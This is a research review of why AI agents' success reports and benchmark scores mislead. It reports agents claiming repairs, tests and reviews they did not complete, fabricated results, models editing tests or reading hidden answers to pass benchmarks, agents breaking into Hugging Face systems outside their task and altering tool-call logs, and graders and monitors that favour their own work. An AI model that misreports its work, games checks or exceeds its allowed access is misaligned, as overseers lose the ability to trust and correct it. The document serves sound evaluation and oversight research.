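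In each of the 11 false reports, the agent wrote a test entry to the database during the brief interval before the fault returned. The entry succeeded, and the agent ran no further checks. Each log therefore contains a repair followed by a genuine successful check, as it would after a lasting repair. A second check a few seconds later would have shown that the fault had returned.

*Incident-Arena* presents this as a test of its grading software, which marked all 11 runs as failures, and not as an estimate of how often agents make the mistake. It used a single agent configuration and a deliberately awkward fault. But intermittent software faults are common enough that one passing probe is weak evidence of a repair.

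### A browser agent that reported no failures

An agent can also misinterpret what it correctly observes. An independent developer asked a browser agent running on Llama-3.3-70B to log in to a practice website. The agent typed the username and password, clicked the login button and saw a "Logout" link, which it correctly took to mean that the login had worked. In many runs it then clicked the link and logged itself out. In one of these runs it finally reported that the visible "Login" link showed a successful login.

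The run looks successful in the log, which lists four actions, a sensible reason for each and no error message. The developer found the mistake because a separate program checked the page after the agent stopped. The developer had set the condition for success before the run and kept it from the agent. The program recorded a *silent failure* if the agent claimed success but the page did not meet the condition.

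This happened in 34 of 89 login runs with Llama. The rate varied from 10% to 60% between sessions, although the code and prompt stayed the same. With three decoy links added at the top of the page, so that "Logout" was no longer the first link, the failure did not occur in any of 26 runs. The developer does not consider this a fix, because the agent still did not recognise when it had finished and another layout could bring the failure back.

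The main experiment used two other models, Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b. Each model attempted each of four tasks twenty times, for 160 runs. The tasks were to log in, reach a target number of page elements, operate controls that change as the page is used, and delete elements until one remained. The table gives the number of silent failures.

| Task | Mistral Small | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
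| Login | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Element count | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Dynamic controls | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Delete to one | 12 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The agent never reported a failure. It claimed success in 155 of the 160 runs, but the claim was true in only 64 of them (41%). The other 91 were silent failures. In the remaining five runs, all with Mistral Small on the deletion task, the agent reached its step limit without reaching a conclusion.

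That 41% depends on the choice of tasks, and easier ones would have raised it. A better measure is how much the reports should change a reader's mind. The agent claimed success in all 64 successful runs and in 91 of the 96 failed runs (about 95%). The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.05, so a claim of success is almost no evidence that the agent did the task.

In a separate condition, the developer cleared the browser's cookies halfway through the task and reloaded the page, which ended the session. Mistral Small reported the failure honestly in 18 of 20 runs because it noticed that the login page had returned. An evaluator who tests honesty only with failures this obvious could conclude that the agent's reports are much more reliable than they are.

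One person designed, ran and checked this experiment, and nobody has replicated it. It covered only eight combinations of task and model, and twenty runs are enough to distinguish 2 failures from 12 but not 12 from 14. The company hosting Llama-3.3-70B has since withdrawn it, so the login failures can no longer be reproduced there.

The developer also found five errors in the experiment's software. One script looked for a pattern only among the silent failures, so it could not have found a counterexample. Another error put a description of the planned disruption into the agent's prompt, and three conditions then showed no silent failures. Those results looked like evidence of a remedy until the developer found the error.

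### Reports of tests that never ran

In the most extreme cases, the agent reports work it did not do at all. In *AgentSWE* (2026), models had to build or improve other agents and then report on the result. The evaluators compared each report with the recorded actions, the delivered files and the feedback the model had received. They counted a report as unsupported only if the records contradicted it, and found nine such reports, all of which claimed the work was complete.

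Six of the nine cases came from tasks to build a new agent. In four of these, the model reported that code worked or had been verified, but the final version of the code, or of the part in question, had never run. In another, Qwen3.6 reported that a web-research agent was validated and that every citation led to a source, even though the grader's feedback one round earlier was that no citations matched.

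If an agent reports a test it never ran, the developer can easily catch this with a log the agent did not write, because the log will have no matching command. If the agent writes the log, it can add a false entry that may look like any other. The developer then needs some other trace to identify the false entry, such as a record from the machine that would have executed the test.

Research agents can invent experimental results in the same way. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports that about 80% of the cases inspected in MLR-Bench, a benchmark for research agents, contained fabricated or invalidated results. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks when none had passed verification.

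*Beyond fabrication* also separates invented numbers from misattributed ones, which come from a real run but appear in the report under the wrong experiment or metric. A search of the log may not find an invented accuracy of 84%, but it will find a misattributed one, so a reviewer who only searches for the number may wrongly accept the claim. The reviewer also has to check which run produced the number.

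*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines reports from ordinary programming work. The researchers randomly sampled 500 sessions from a collection of conversations between developers and coding agents, selected one report from each session that contained any, and kept 435 after excluding unsuitable or unclear cases. One researcher compared each report with the conversation and tool records that preceded it, and another verified the result. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the 435 reports (37.24%).

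The 37% of sessions counted by Yang and colleagues includes those with faulty technical explanations or claims that go further than the evidence, as well as those with invented tests. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user objected, 69.3% overstated the success of the task. In one example, an agent said that its change would create missing database tables. It had made the change, but the new code discarded every instruction it was supposed to run because each one began with a comment.

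False claims of this kind are rare in some settings. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) compared final messages with command logs in small programming tasks and counted runs in which an agent claimed that tests passed without running any, hid a destructive command or barely mentioned its edits. Gemini CLI did one of these in five of 18 runs and Claude Code in two, while most configurations never did. These behaviors may be rare partly because short tasks give an agent less to skip.

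### When a probe returns an error

Sometimes a probe starts but returns no usable answer. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes software that keeps a language-model agent running for weeks and tests incoming messages for attacks. The software launches the probes, but a language model has to answer them. For each request, the software puts a new random token into the model's context. It then checks whether the model follows instructions planted in the message and whether the token appears in the output. If either happens, the software rejects the message.

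If the model returns an error instead, Springdrift treats the probe as inconclusive and lets the message continue to the next safety check. After three failed probes in a row, it warns that the model behind the probes may be degraded. Rejecting a message after every error would probably have blocked a lot of harmless ones, because Brady's system had 714 model timeouts across all its work, not only the probes, during a 23-day deployment.

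An inconclusive result is useful only if it is recorded separately from a pass. In a summary that lists only detected attacks, a probe that crashed looks the same as a probe that found nothing. The attack itself may also cause the error. If a hostile message is so long that the model times out, the probe will be inconclusive for the message it was meant to catch.

Warning after three consecutive failures detects a complete breakdown quickly but can miss a partial one. If only every third probe works, two thirds of the results are missing and the warning is never triggered. If each probe has an independent 20% chance of failing, the first run of three failures takes about 155 probes on average, by which time about 31 results are missing. With a 50% chance, it takes about 14 probes.

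A developer could also set an alarm on the share of probes that were inconclusive over the past day. Springdrift keeps an append-only log of every model call, so an operator can calculate this share afterwards. The developer of a self-testing assistant should record passes, failures and errors in separate columns.

### Rewarding an honest report

Developers could also try to make the agent's report more truthful. When a single reward covers the whole attempt, a convincing claim of success can score higher than an accurate account of a failure. In confession training, the model writes a second report after finishing its task, and the reward for this report depends only on its honesty. Admitting a skipped test therefore does not lower the model's reward for the task.

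OpenAI has used a related method. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed false claims by its model o3 to graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI reports that it reduced such claims by training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure.

There is some reason to expect such admissions to be useful. In *AgentSWE*, 21 reports admitted failure or only partial completion, and the records contradicted none of them. Agents can also report honestly on long projects. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) examined the code and model calls behind two papers written by agents and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents also dropped attractive claims in favour of negative results. Five subagents, helpers to which the main agent delegates work, misreported results. The main agent caught all five, but it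 had instructions to double-check their work. Two papers are also a small sample.

Later models still make false reports. Smyth and colleagues tested three GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI released after its work on o3. In runs where these models left files unread, they claimed a complete review 48.4% of the time, and 93.6% of the time they either made that claim or didn't mention the gap. There was no comparison with the same models without the training, so these results don't show whether it had an effect. The training may have taught the models to admit when a task is impossible, but not when they skipped part of a tedious one.

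Training an agent to report honestly also requires logs or other outside evidence of what happened, even if the aim is to rely on the agent's word later. A grader that has only the report can reward a confession or a claim of success for being convincing, whether or not it is true.

An honest agent can report only the problems it has noticed. In the file reviews, the agent's context showed which files it had opened, so it had the information to report accurately, and better training could plausibly help it do so. The database agent had seen its test entry succeed and had no sign that the fault had returned, so it could have answered every question about its work honestly and still reported a repair that had not lasted.

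## When the agent can change the place where it is measured

A developer can have an outside program start and count the probes instead of the agent. This closes the gaps in the log, but the verdict may still depend on files or programs the agent can change. Most of the evidence of this problem comes from coding and computer-security tests.

### Why the tests run within the agent's reach

A grader can check a quiz answer against a key, but usually has to run a program to find out whether it works. A typical coding benchmark gives the agent a software project with a known bug. The agent edits the project, and the harness then runs tests on the result and counts the passes. The agent's code runs along with the tests, often with access to the same files.

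Testers normally run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent can affect outside it. If the agent deletes every file in the sandbox, the tester's computer is unharmed. But the tests, the software that runs them and the record of the results are often in the sandbox too, so the sandbox doesn't protect them from the agent.

*Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto et al., 2026) compares how existing frameworks handle this. Inspect AI keeps its scoring program outside the sandbox, but that program typically runs the agent's code in the same sandbox where the agent worked. SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs from open-source projects, copies the agent's changes into a fresh environment but reads the verdict from a test log that the agent's code can influence. In both cases, a sound scoring program can still receive false information.

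The known problems fall into four main groups.

| Problem | How the score goes wrong | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the expected answers | The agent finds an answer, hidden test or reference solution and copies it | A model copied official fixes from a project's version history |
| False reports of success | The grader accepts a "passed" message that the agent's code produced | One added file could make almost every SWE-bench task count as solved |
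| Changed tests or tools | The test no longer checks what its author intended | A model replaced the scoring program with one that accepted every submission |
| Leftovers from an earlier test | Files or programs from one test alter the next | In a task with two parts, code from the first part could alter the program tested in the second |

Houlamy and colleagues also list outputs designed to confuse or overload the grader, and misuse of network access that the test permits.

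Any of these can cause a shared failure. Seeded faults would not reveal it, because ordinary programs with planted bugs leave the tests alone.

### An audit of ten benchmarks

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to search benchmarks for these weaknesses. The agent first finds where the scoring depends on something the subject can influence. It then lists the flaws and writes a program that tries to get the highest possible score without doing the tasks. The program must run through the benchmark's official entry point and use only the information and actions available to a model in a normal test.

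BenchJack got near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks without solving any tasks. The exception was AgentBench, which combines very different kinds of task, but BenchJack could still exploit every task in its database section.

The audit found 219 distinct flaws, most of which affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. The near-perfect scores came from flaws that affected every task, so fixing dozens of single-task flaws would have done little to limit how far someone could inflate the total. In six of the ten benchmarks, the main flaw was that the agent and grader shared an environment, that the grader accepted output the agent could alter, or both.

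Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent patch the benchmarks. The patches stopped almost all of the original exploits, but when BenchJack searched again, only four of the patches had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, and Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a command line, remained highly exploitable. Wang and colleagues conclude that such flaws require a redesign.

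Repeated patching worked better on the four benchmarks with sounder designs. After three rounds, BenchJack found that fewer than 10% of their tasks were exploitable, and it found none in two of the benchmarks. Those two may still have exploitable tasks that BenchJack missed. Claude Code did both the attacking and the patching, so a weakness it overlooks in both roles would count as fixed.

The audit shows how far someone could inflate these scores, but not how often models do so in ordinary tests.

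### How often models do it

CAISI looked for cheating in the logs of its past evaluations. Three reviewer models read each transcript, the record of the agent's messages, commands and results. They also received a list of known ways to cheat on the benchmark, examples of what did and did not count as cheating, the original score and the intended solution. Each reviewer rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases with an average of at least 5. The intended solution helped considerably, because without it the reviewers had often flagged legitimate solutions to security challenges.

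Successful cheating was fairly rare on most benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI found that o4-mini passed 5 of 498 tasks (1%) with changes that satisfied the tests but would not have fixed the bug. In one case it disabled the failing check. The model o3 passed two tasks after reading a newer version of the code that already contained the fix. CAISI found no successful cases of either kind for GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. On CVE-Bench, where the agent must exploit a specified software vulnerability, five models got credit on some tasks by causing the required effect without exploiting that vulnerability, and several of them found the same loopholes.

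Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models shown in CAISI's Cybench results tried at least once to guess the secret string, and none succeeded. Several models edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, but this had no effect because the scoring system restores the original files before grading. The low success rate therefore depends partly on what the benchmark blocks, since the same edits could have raised the score if the files had not been restored.

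*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured the tendency more directly by giving models coding tasks that they could not complete honestly. The researchers altered the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the written task descriptions. The instructions told the agent to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if it found that a test was wrong. An agent that followed these instructions should score 0%.

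Each task had two versions. One changed the expected result of a single test, for example from 4 to 5. The other kept the original test and added a second one that contradicted it. On SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in the first version and 54% in the second. On a set of shorter, self-contained programming problems, it passed 2.9% in the first version.

The 54% figure is the stronger evidence of cheating. When only one test is wrong, an agent might reasonably decide that the test is right and the description is out of date. No ordinary program can satisfy two contradictory tests, so an agent that passes both must have altered the tests or written code that treats them specially.

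Letting agents submit several times and telling them which tests had failed raised the average cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%. Agents cheated more often on the impossible versions of tasks that were originally easy than on those of tasks that were originally hard, perhaps because difficult code takes longer to understand, even for an agent looking for a shortcut.

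Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but it also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks. Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored those scores and stopped agents from passing by editing the test files. They could still write code that recognised a particular test.

In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it. According to CyberScoop, these were GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. This rate doesn't show that GPT-5.4 cheats less than GPT-5 did on ImpossibleBench, because AISI's security challenges had a legitimate solution, while ImpossibleBench can be passed only by cheating.

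### Three estimates for one model

METR's (2026) estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon shows how much cheating can change a headline number. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, gives a model software tasks of many lengths, measured by how long a skilled person needs for each. It then estimates the time horizon, which is the task length at which the model's success rate falls to 50%.

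METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same agent harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to get information about hidden tests. METR then calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
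|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in all three. Some of this spread comes from the small number of long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a suite of 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five are meant to take 16 hours or more.

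With so few tasks, a few verdicts can decide the result. Suppose a model honestly solves one of five long tasks, honestly fails another and cheats on the other three. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. If the tester discards the three attempts that involved cheating, the rate is 50%, based on two tasks.

METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. The first depends on how well METR detects cheating and assumes that the model could not have honestly solved the tasks it cheated on. The second discards the cheating attempts, which left no data for several informative long tasks, so its interval runs to 11,400 hours. Discarding them also creates informative missingness, since the tasks on which a model cheats may well be ones it would otherwise have failed. The last counts work the model did not do as success, and it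 is far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

Even the 11.3-hour estimate could be too high, because any cheating that METR failed to detect still counts as success.

METR concluded from other evidence, namely the long-term trend and benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of existing models on software and research tasks. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

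### Accident, shortcut or intent

An agent can interfere with a test by accident, for example by deleting a test file. It can pass using a shortcut that the tester did not clearly rule out. Or it can knowingly break a rule, and perhaps hide what it did. The score can be equally wrong in all three cases, so CAISI defines cheating by what the evaluator intended and does not try to judge what the model understood.

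CAISI's instructions show why that judgement is difficult. When CAISI reviewed its prompts, it found that it had not told models to avoid using Cybench walkthroughs or to use only the specified vulnerability on CVE-Bench. GPT-4o therefore broke no explicit rule about which vulnerability to use when it crashed a server by flooding it with data. CAISI has since added both rules.

Rerunning a test with different instructions can show how much of the behaviour comes from ambiguity. On the shorter ImpossibleBench problems with contradictory tests, Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% by replacing a request to pass all the tests with an instruction to stop if a test was wrong. GPT-5 could evidently follow the rule when the prompt stated it clearly. But o3 still cheated on 33% of these problems under the new instruction, and on the SWE-bench tasks a similar change only reduced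 GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%.

On those harder tasks, letting the agent flag the task for a person and stop work helped much more. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Much of the cheating by the two OpenAI models therefore seems to have been shortcuts they took because they had no accepted way to finish.

The motive for a clear violation can still be uncertain. In one ImpossibleBench task, Claude Opus 4.1 had to make a program use a new setting in place of an outdated one, but the altered test required the outdated setting to take priority. The model wrote code that passed the test and justified it as "backward compatibility". Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether this explanation was an excuse or a misunderstanding.

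The best evidence of intent comes from agents that acknowledge a rule and then break it, or try to conceal what they did. Both happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents took part, even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

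The agents seem to have been trying to learn how the scorer worked more than to steal the answer keys. They already had a way to produce the answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this. Unintended faults in the benchmark had also made many of the agents' tasks impossible, much like the tasks in ImpossibleBench.

Interference may be deliberate even when the model writes no such reasoning. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before acting, and did not reliably admit it when asked. Current evidence can often show that a model interfered with a test, and sometimes that it did so knowingly. Confirming an accident is much harder, because a careless deletion and a deliberate one may leave the same command in the log.

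### What logs add and what they miss

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that a pass or fail result alone can't justify trust in an agent. A pass may come from a shortcut and a failure from a broken tool or a faulty answer key, and evaluators can only tell by reading the log. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) likewise uses logs to check whether an evaluation worked as intended.

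Kirgis and colleagues tested this on τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer. They found errors or ambiguities in 25 of its 50 tasks. An agent's score was the estimated share of tasks it would get right five times out of five. Removing those 25 tasks raised the average score of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%.

The researchers began their search with tasks that agents almost never passed, and removing such tasks raises the average whether or not the tasks are faulty. Whether the higher average is more accurate therefore depends on the researchers' manual check of each task. If they judged the tasks correctly, the original benchmark made the agents look about half as reliable as they were.

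The logs also showed that customers who kept pushing for an exception to company policy were about four times as likely to get one from GPT-4 Turbo as from Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two models had similar scores.

Kirgis and colleagues recommend that evaluators first count how often a behaviour occurs in passed runs and in failed runs. If almost all the cheating is in failed runs, as CAISI found on several benchmarks, it has done little to inflate the score. Kirgis and colleagues also recommend checking automated labels against human judgements on transcripts that were not used to write the labelling rules.

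Kirgis and colleagues reject the objection that a well-designed benchmark would make reading transcripts unnecessary, because designers can't foresee every shortcut. The BenchJack results support them, since new exploits kept appearing after the first round of patches. A more serious objection is that people can't read every transcript. AISI has analysed almost 6,400, each equivalent to dozens of pages. Evaluators therefore increasingly use models to read transcripts, and those models make mistakes too. Kirgis and colleagues answer that finding a particular behaviour in a transcript is easier than carrying out the task.

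ImpossibleBench only partly supports that answer. Its model-based monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the shorter problems, but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks. One missed case was the "backward compatibility" solution, which the monitor classified as legitimate. If a monitor with the SWE-bench detection rate finds ten cheating runs and raises no false alarms, the true number is probably around 15 to 24. Giving the monitor the intended solution, as CAISI did, might improve detection.

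A reviewer also sees only what the log records. METR found signs of altered tool calls, where the transcript shows one command but a different one ran, in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7%) from the Hugging Face incident. All the examples METR saw were small tests of the technique, but it could not rule out larger ones that were harder to detect. OpenAI kept these transcripts outside the agents' sandboxes, but they were still wrong in places because some agents had broken out and replaced part of the system that ran their commands.

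## When a model grades its own work or that of a similar model

Evaluators often use a language model as the grader. The grader may be the model being tested, another copy of it, or a related model from the same company. Some developers use such graders for results in a system card, the report they publish with a new model.

Suppose someone tells the calendar assistant on a Wednesday that a dental appointment has moved to "next Friday", meaning Friday of the following week. The assistant books it for two days later, and a grader built on the same model reads the original message and accepts the wrong date. The grader may have favoured the answer because the style is close to its own (*self-preference*). It may have been lenient because the answer appeared in the conversation as its own earlier message (*self-attribution bias*). Or it may have interpreted "next Friday" the same way the assistant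 did.

An impartial grader could still misread the message, and it would then accept the wrong date from any author and reject the right one. Hiding the author's identity from the grader, as medical trials hide the treatment from the people who assess patients, can reduce favouritism but can't correct a misreading.

### Self-preference and real quality

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) describes self-preference as a model rating its own texts above others that human annotators consider equally good. The paper found that the better a model was at recognising its own texts, the more it favoured them.

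A model may usually pick its own answers because they are better, so the preference alone doesn't show bias. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested this possibility with maths, factual and programming questions that have checkable answers. Eleven models each compared their own answers with those of seven other models, without seeing who had written what. Models that solved more problems were generally also better judges. On maths problems that only one of the two models had solved, Qwen2.5-72B was right 96.6% of the time when it chose its own answer.

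But when Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and the other model was right, it still chose its own answer 86% of the time in maths and 73% of the time on factual questions. Stronger models tended to do worse on this measure, although they gave fewer wrong answers.

These results are compatible. In 100 comparisons where exactly one answer is right, the judge's own answer might be right in 96. If the judge picks its own answer in all 96 and in three of the other four, 97% of its votes for itself are correct, but it has missed three of its four errors. A developer who wants a grader to find errors should care more about the share of errors it misses.

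A judge may favor its own wrong answer because the answer is its own, or because it can't solve the problem and would accept a wrong answer from anyone. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues separated these two explanations in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026). For each question the judge had got wrong, they replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer and repeated the comparison. They counted only the difference between the two results as self-preference.

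On 50 factual questions, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average 62% chance of being the better answer. It gave other models' wrong answers about 43%, so its self-preference was the difference, 19 percentage points. Across all their experiments, Roytburg and colleagues found that on average 89.6% of the self-preference measured by earlier methods also appeared when the judge assessed another model's wrong answer.

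Some bias remained, especially in the larger Qwen models. In a test with news summaries, GPT-4 was less likely to choose its own inferior summary than another model's, although GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior. Both studies mostly used models that are now old, so it is uncertain how much current models prefer their own work.

The 89.6% figure suggests that graders are less biased than they seemed, but not that they are accurate. If a grader accepts wrong answers from every model on questions it can't solve, it needs to be replaced with a grader that can solve them or with an answer key.

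### The same action as the model's own earlier message

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model judges an action differently depending on where it appears in a conversation. Ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rated code patches and actions such as forwarding an email. In the baseline, the action appeared in the user's message in a new conversation. In a second condition, it appeared as the model's own message, and the user then asked for a rating. In a third, the model wrote the patch and rated it in a single reply.

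Software tests showed which patches worked, so Khullar and colleagues could measure how well the ratings separated good patches from bad ones. They used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen good patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen bad one, counting ties as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

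| Where the model rates its own patch | AUROC | Bad patch rated above a good one |
|---|---|---|
| New conversation | 0.99 | About 1 pair in 100 |
| After its previous message | 0.92 | About 8 pairs in 100 |
| In the same reply | 0.89 | About 11 pairs in 100 |

The separation got worse because the ratings of bad patches rose more than those of good ones.

The paper is inconsistent about which model these figures describe. The text names Claude Sonnet 4 as the monitor, the model that checks the work, but the figure's caption describes GPT-5 rating its own patches and Claude Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's. If the caption is right, comparing a model's ratings of its own patches with ratings of another model's also means comparing two monitors. The broader finding doesn't depend on these figures alone, because the researchers also had models rate each other's patches, and the ratings rose mainly when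 the author and the monitor were the same model.

In another experiment, the researchers planted code comments instructing the model to do something insecure, such as running an unsafe command. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed the instruction, so every approval was a mistake. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own work.

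Individual ratings sometimes reversed completely. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but rated it 0 when it appeared as the model's own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

Telling the model who had written the patch made little difference. When the patch appeared in a new conversation, average ratings typically stayed within half a point on the ten-point scale, whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or no author. Removing the author's name while leaving the patch in the model's own message therefore probably does not remove the bias. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason at greater length had no consistent effect either. Chen and colleagues had found that reasoning before a verdict reduced harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues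 got mixed results when they repeated that test with their control.

The obvious remedy is to copy the action into a new conversation before asking for a rating. This takes more compute than a follow-up question, because the model has to process the text again. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, so the size of the bias in long agent sessions is unknown.

### Testing the monitor on someone else's work

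Developers often test a monitor on a fixed set of examples written by people or other models, so every candidate monitor faces the same examples and someone has to label them only once. But such a test can miss self-attribution bias almost entirely. When Khullar and colleagues inserted another model's patches into the conversation as if the monitor had written them, AUROC stayed at 0.99. A developer who saw only this result would overestimate how well the monitor checks its own patches, for which AUROC was 0.89 or 0.92.

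The difference also affects the choice of a cut-off. Suppose a developer blocks every patch that the monitor rates below 5 out of 10. In testing, another model's bad patches get ratings of 2 to 4, so the monitor blocks them all. If the monitor rates its own bad patches two points higher, they get 4 to 6 and many pass. The cut-off that worked in testing is then too low for the patches the monitor rates in use.

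A more realistic test would have the monitor write new patches and rate them in the conversation format the developer plans to use. But a fixed set can also reveal the bias. In scenarios with phishing emails and fake system warnings, ratings shifted even though the monitor had not produced the actions.

### Different models, the same wrong answer

With a grader from another company, a model no longer rates its own work, but the grader may still make the same mistakes as the model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used thousands of multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong.

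| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected from random choice among wrong options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33.3% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did models of similar size. Even after accounting for these factors, they found that more accurate models had more errors in common. Choosing the best available model from a different company as the grader may therefore add less independence than a developer expects.

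Kim and colleagues then used one model as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key for all the others. Such a judge passes a wrong answer if it gave the same one, and it fails a right answer if its own answer was wrong. The invented example below shows how this affects scores when the judge gets 80 of 100 questions right.

| Result | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 55 | 77 |
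| Only the tested model right | 5 | 13 |
| Only the judge right | 25 | 3 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 9 | 4 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 6 | 3 |
| **True score** | **60** | **90** |
| **Score from the judge** | **64** | **81** |

The judge raises the weaker model's score by four points and lowers the stronger model's by nine, even though it favours neither. If the judge and the weaker model had chosen the same wrong answer only a third of the time, as they would by chance, the judge would have passed five wrong answers and failed five right ones, so the weaker model's score would have been correct despite ten wrong verdicts. Kim and colleagues found this pattern in real data. Judges scored weaker models too high, especially those from the judge's own company or family, and stronger models too low.

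### Measuring how similarly two models err

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA) that allows for this. It starts with the probability that the two models would choose the same option:

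observed agreement = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) × p₂(o)

Here p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities the two models give to option *o*, and the sum covers all the options for a question. The next step is to calculate how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree:

chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × average of 1/(n − 1)

The average probability that each model gives to the right answer is *a*, and *n* is the number of options. CAPA is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most there could be:

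CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 0 for two models that agree as often as chance predicts, 1 for two that always agree with complete confidence, and negative for two that agree less often than chance predicts.

Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly and put all their probability on one option per question. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3, or about 0.653. Both are right on 74 questions and both are wrong on 14, choosing the same wrong option on 10 of the 14. Observed agreement is therefore (74 + 10) / 100, or 0.84, and CAPA is (0.84 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.54.

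If the models had chosen different wrong options on all 14 questions, CAPA would have been 0.25. An older measure, error consistency, would have been about 0.63 in both cases because it records only whether each model was right or wrong. The distinction matters for a judge because it is more likely to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). The correlation between a model's score and its similarity to the judge averaged 0.84 across all the judges. After the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, depending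 on the judge.

Goel and colleagues call this "affinity bias", after interviewers who favour candidates similar to themselves. But the judges had to rely on their own knowledge, so they would have given higher marks to models that shared their misconceptions even without favouritism. The experiment doesn't show how much of the correlation comes from each cause.

Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. This is a correlation in multiple-choice data, and they say that establishing a cause would require making a model less similar to others without making it less capable.

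Errors in the answer keys could explain part of the trend. As models improve, questions with a wrong key make up a larger share of their apparent mistakes, and good models tend to give the same correct answer to those questions.

### Newer models and panels of judges

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) also found shared errors in newer models, which it tested by having them pick the better of two responses. On the RewardBench benchmark, the errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one, whose parameters anyone can download, was only 0.07.

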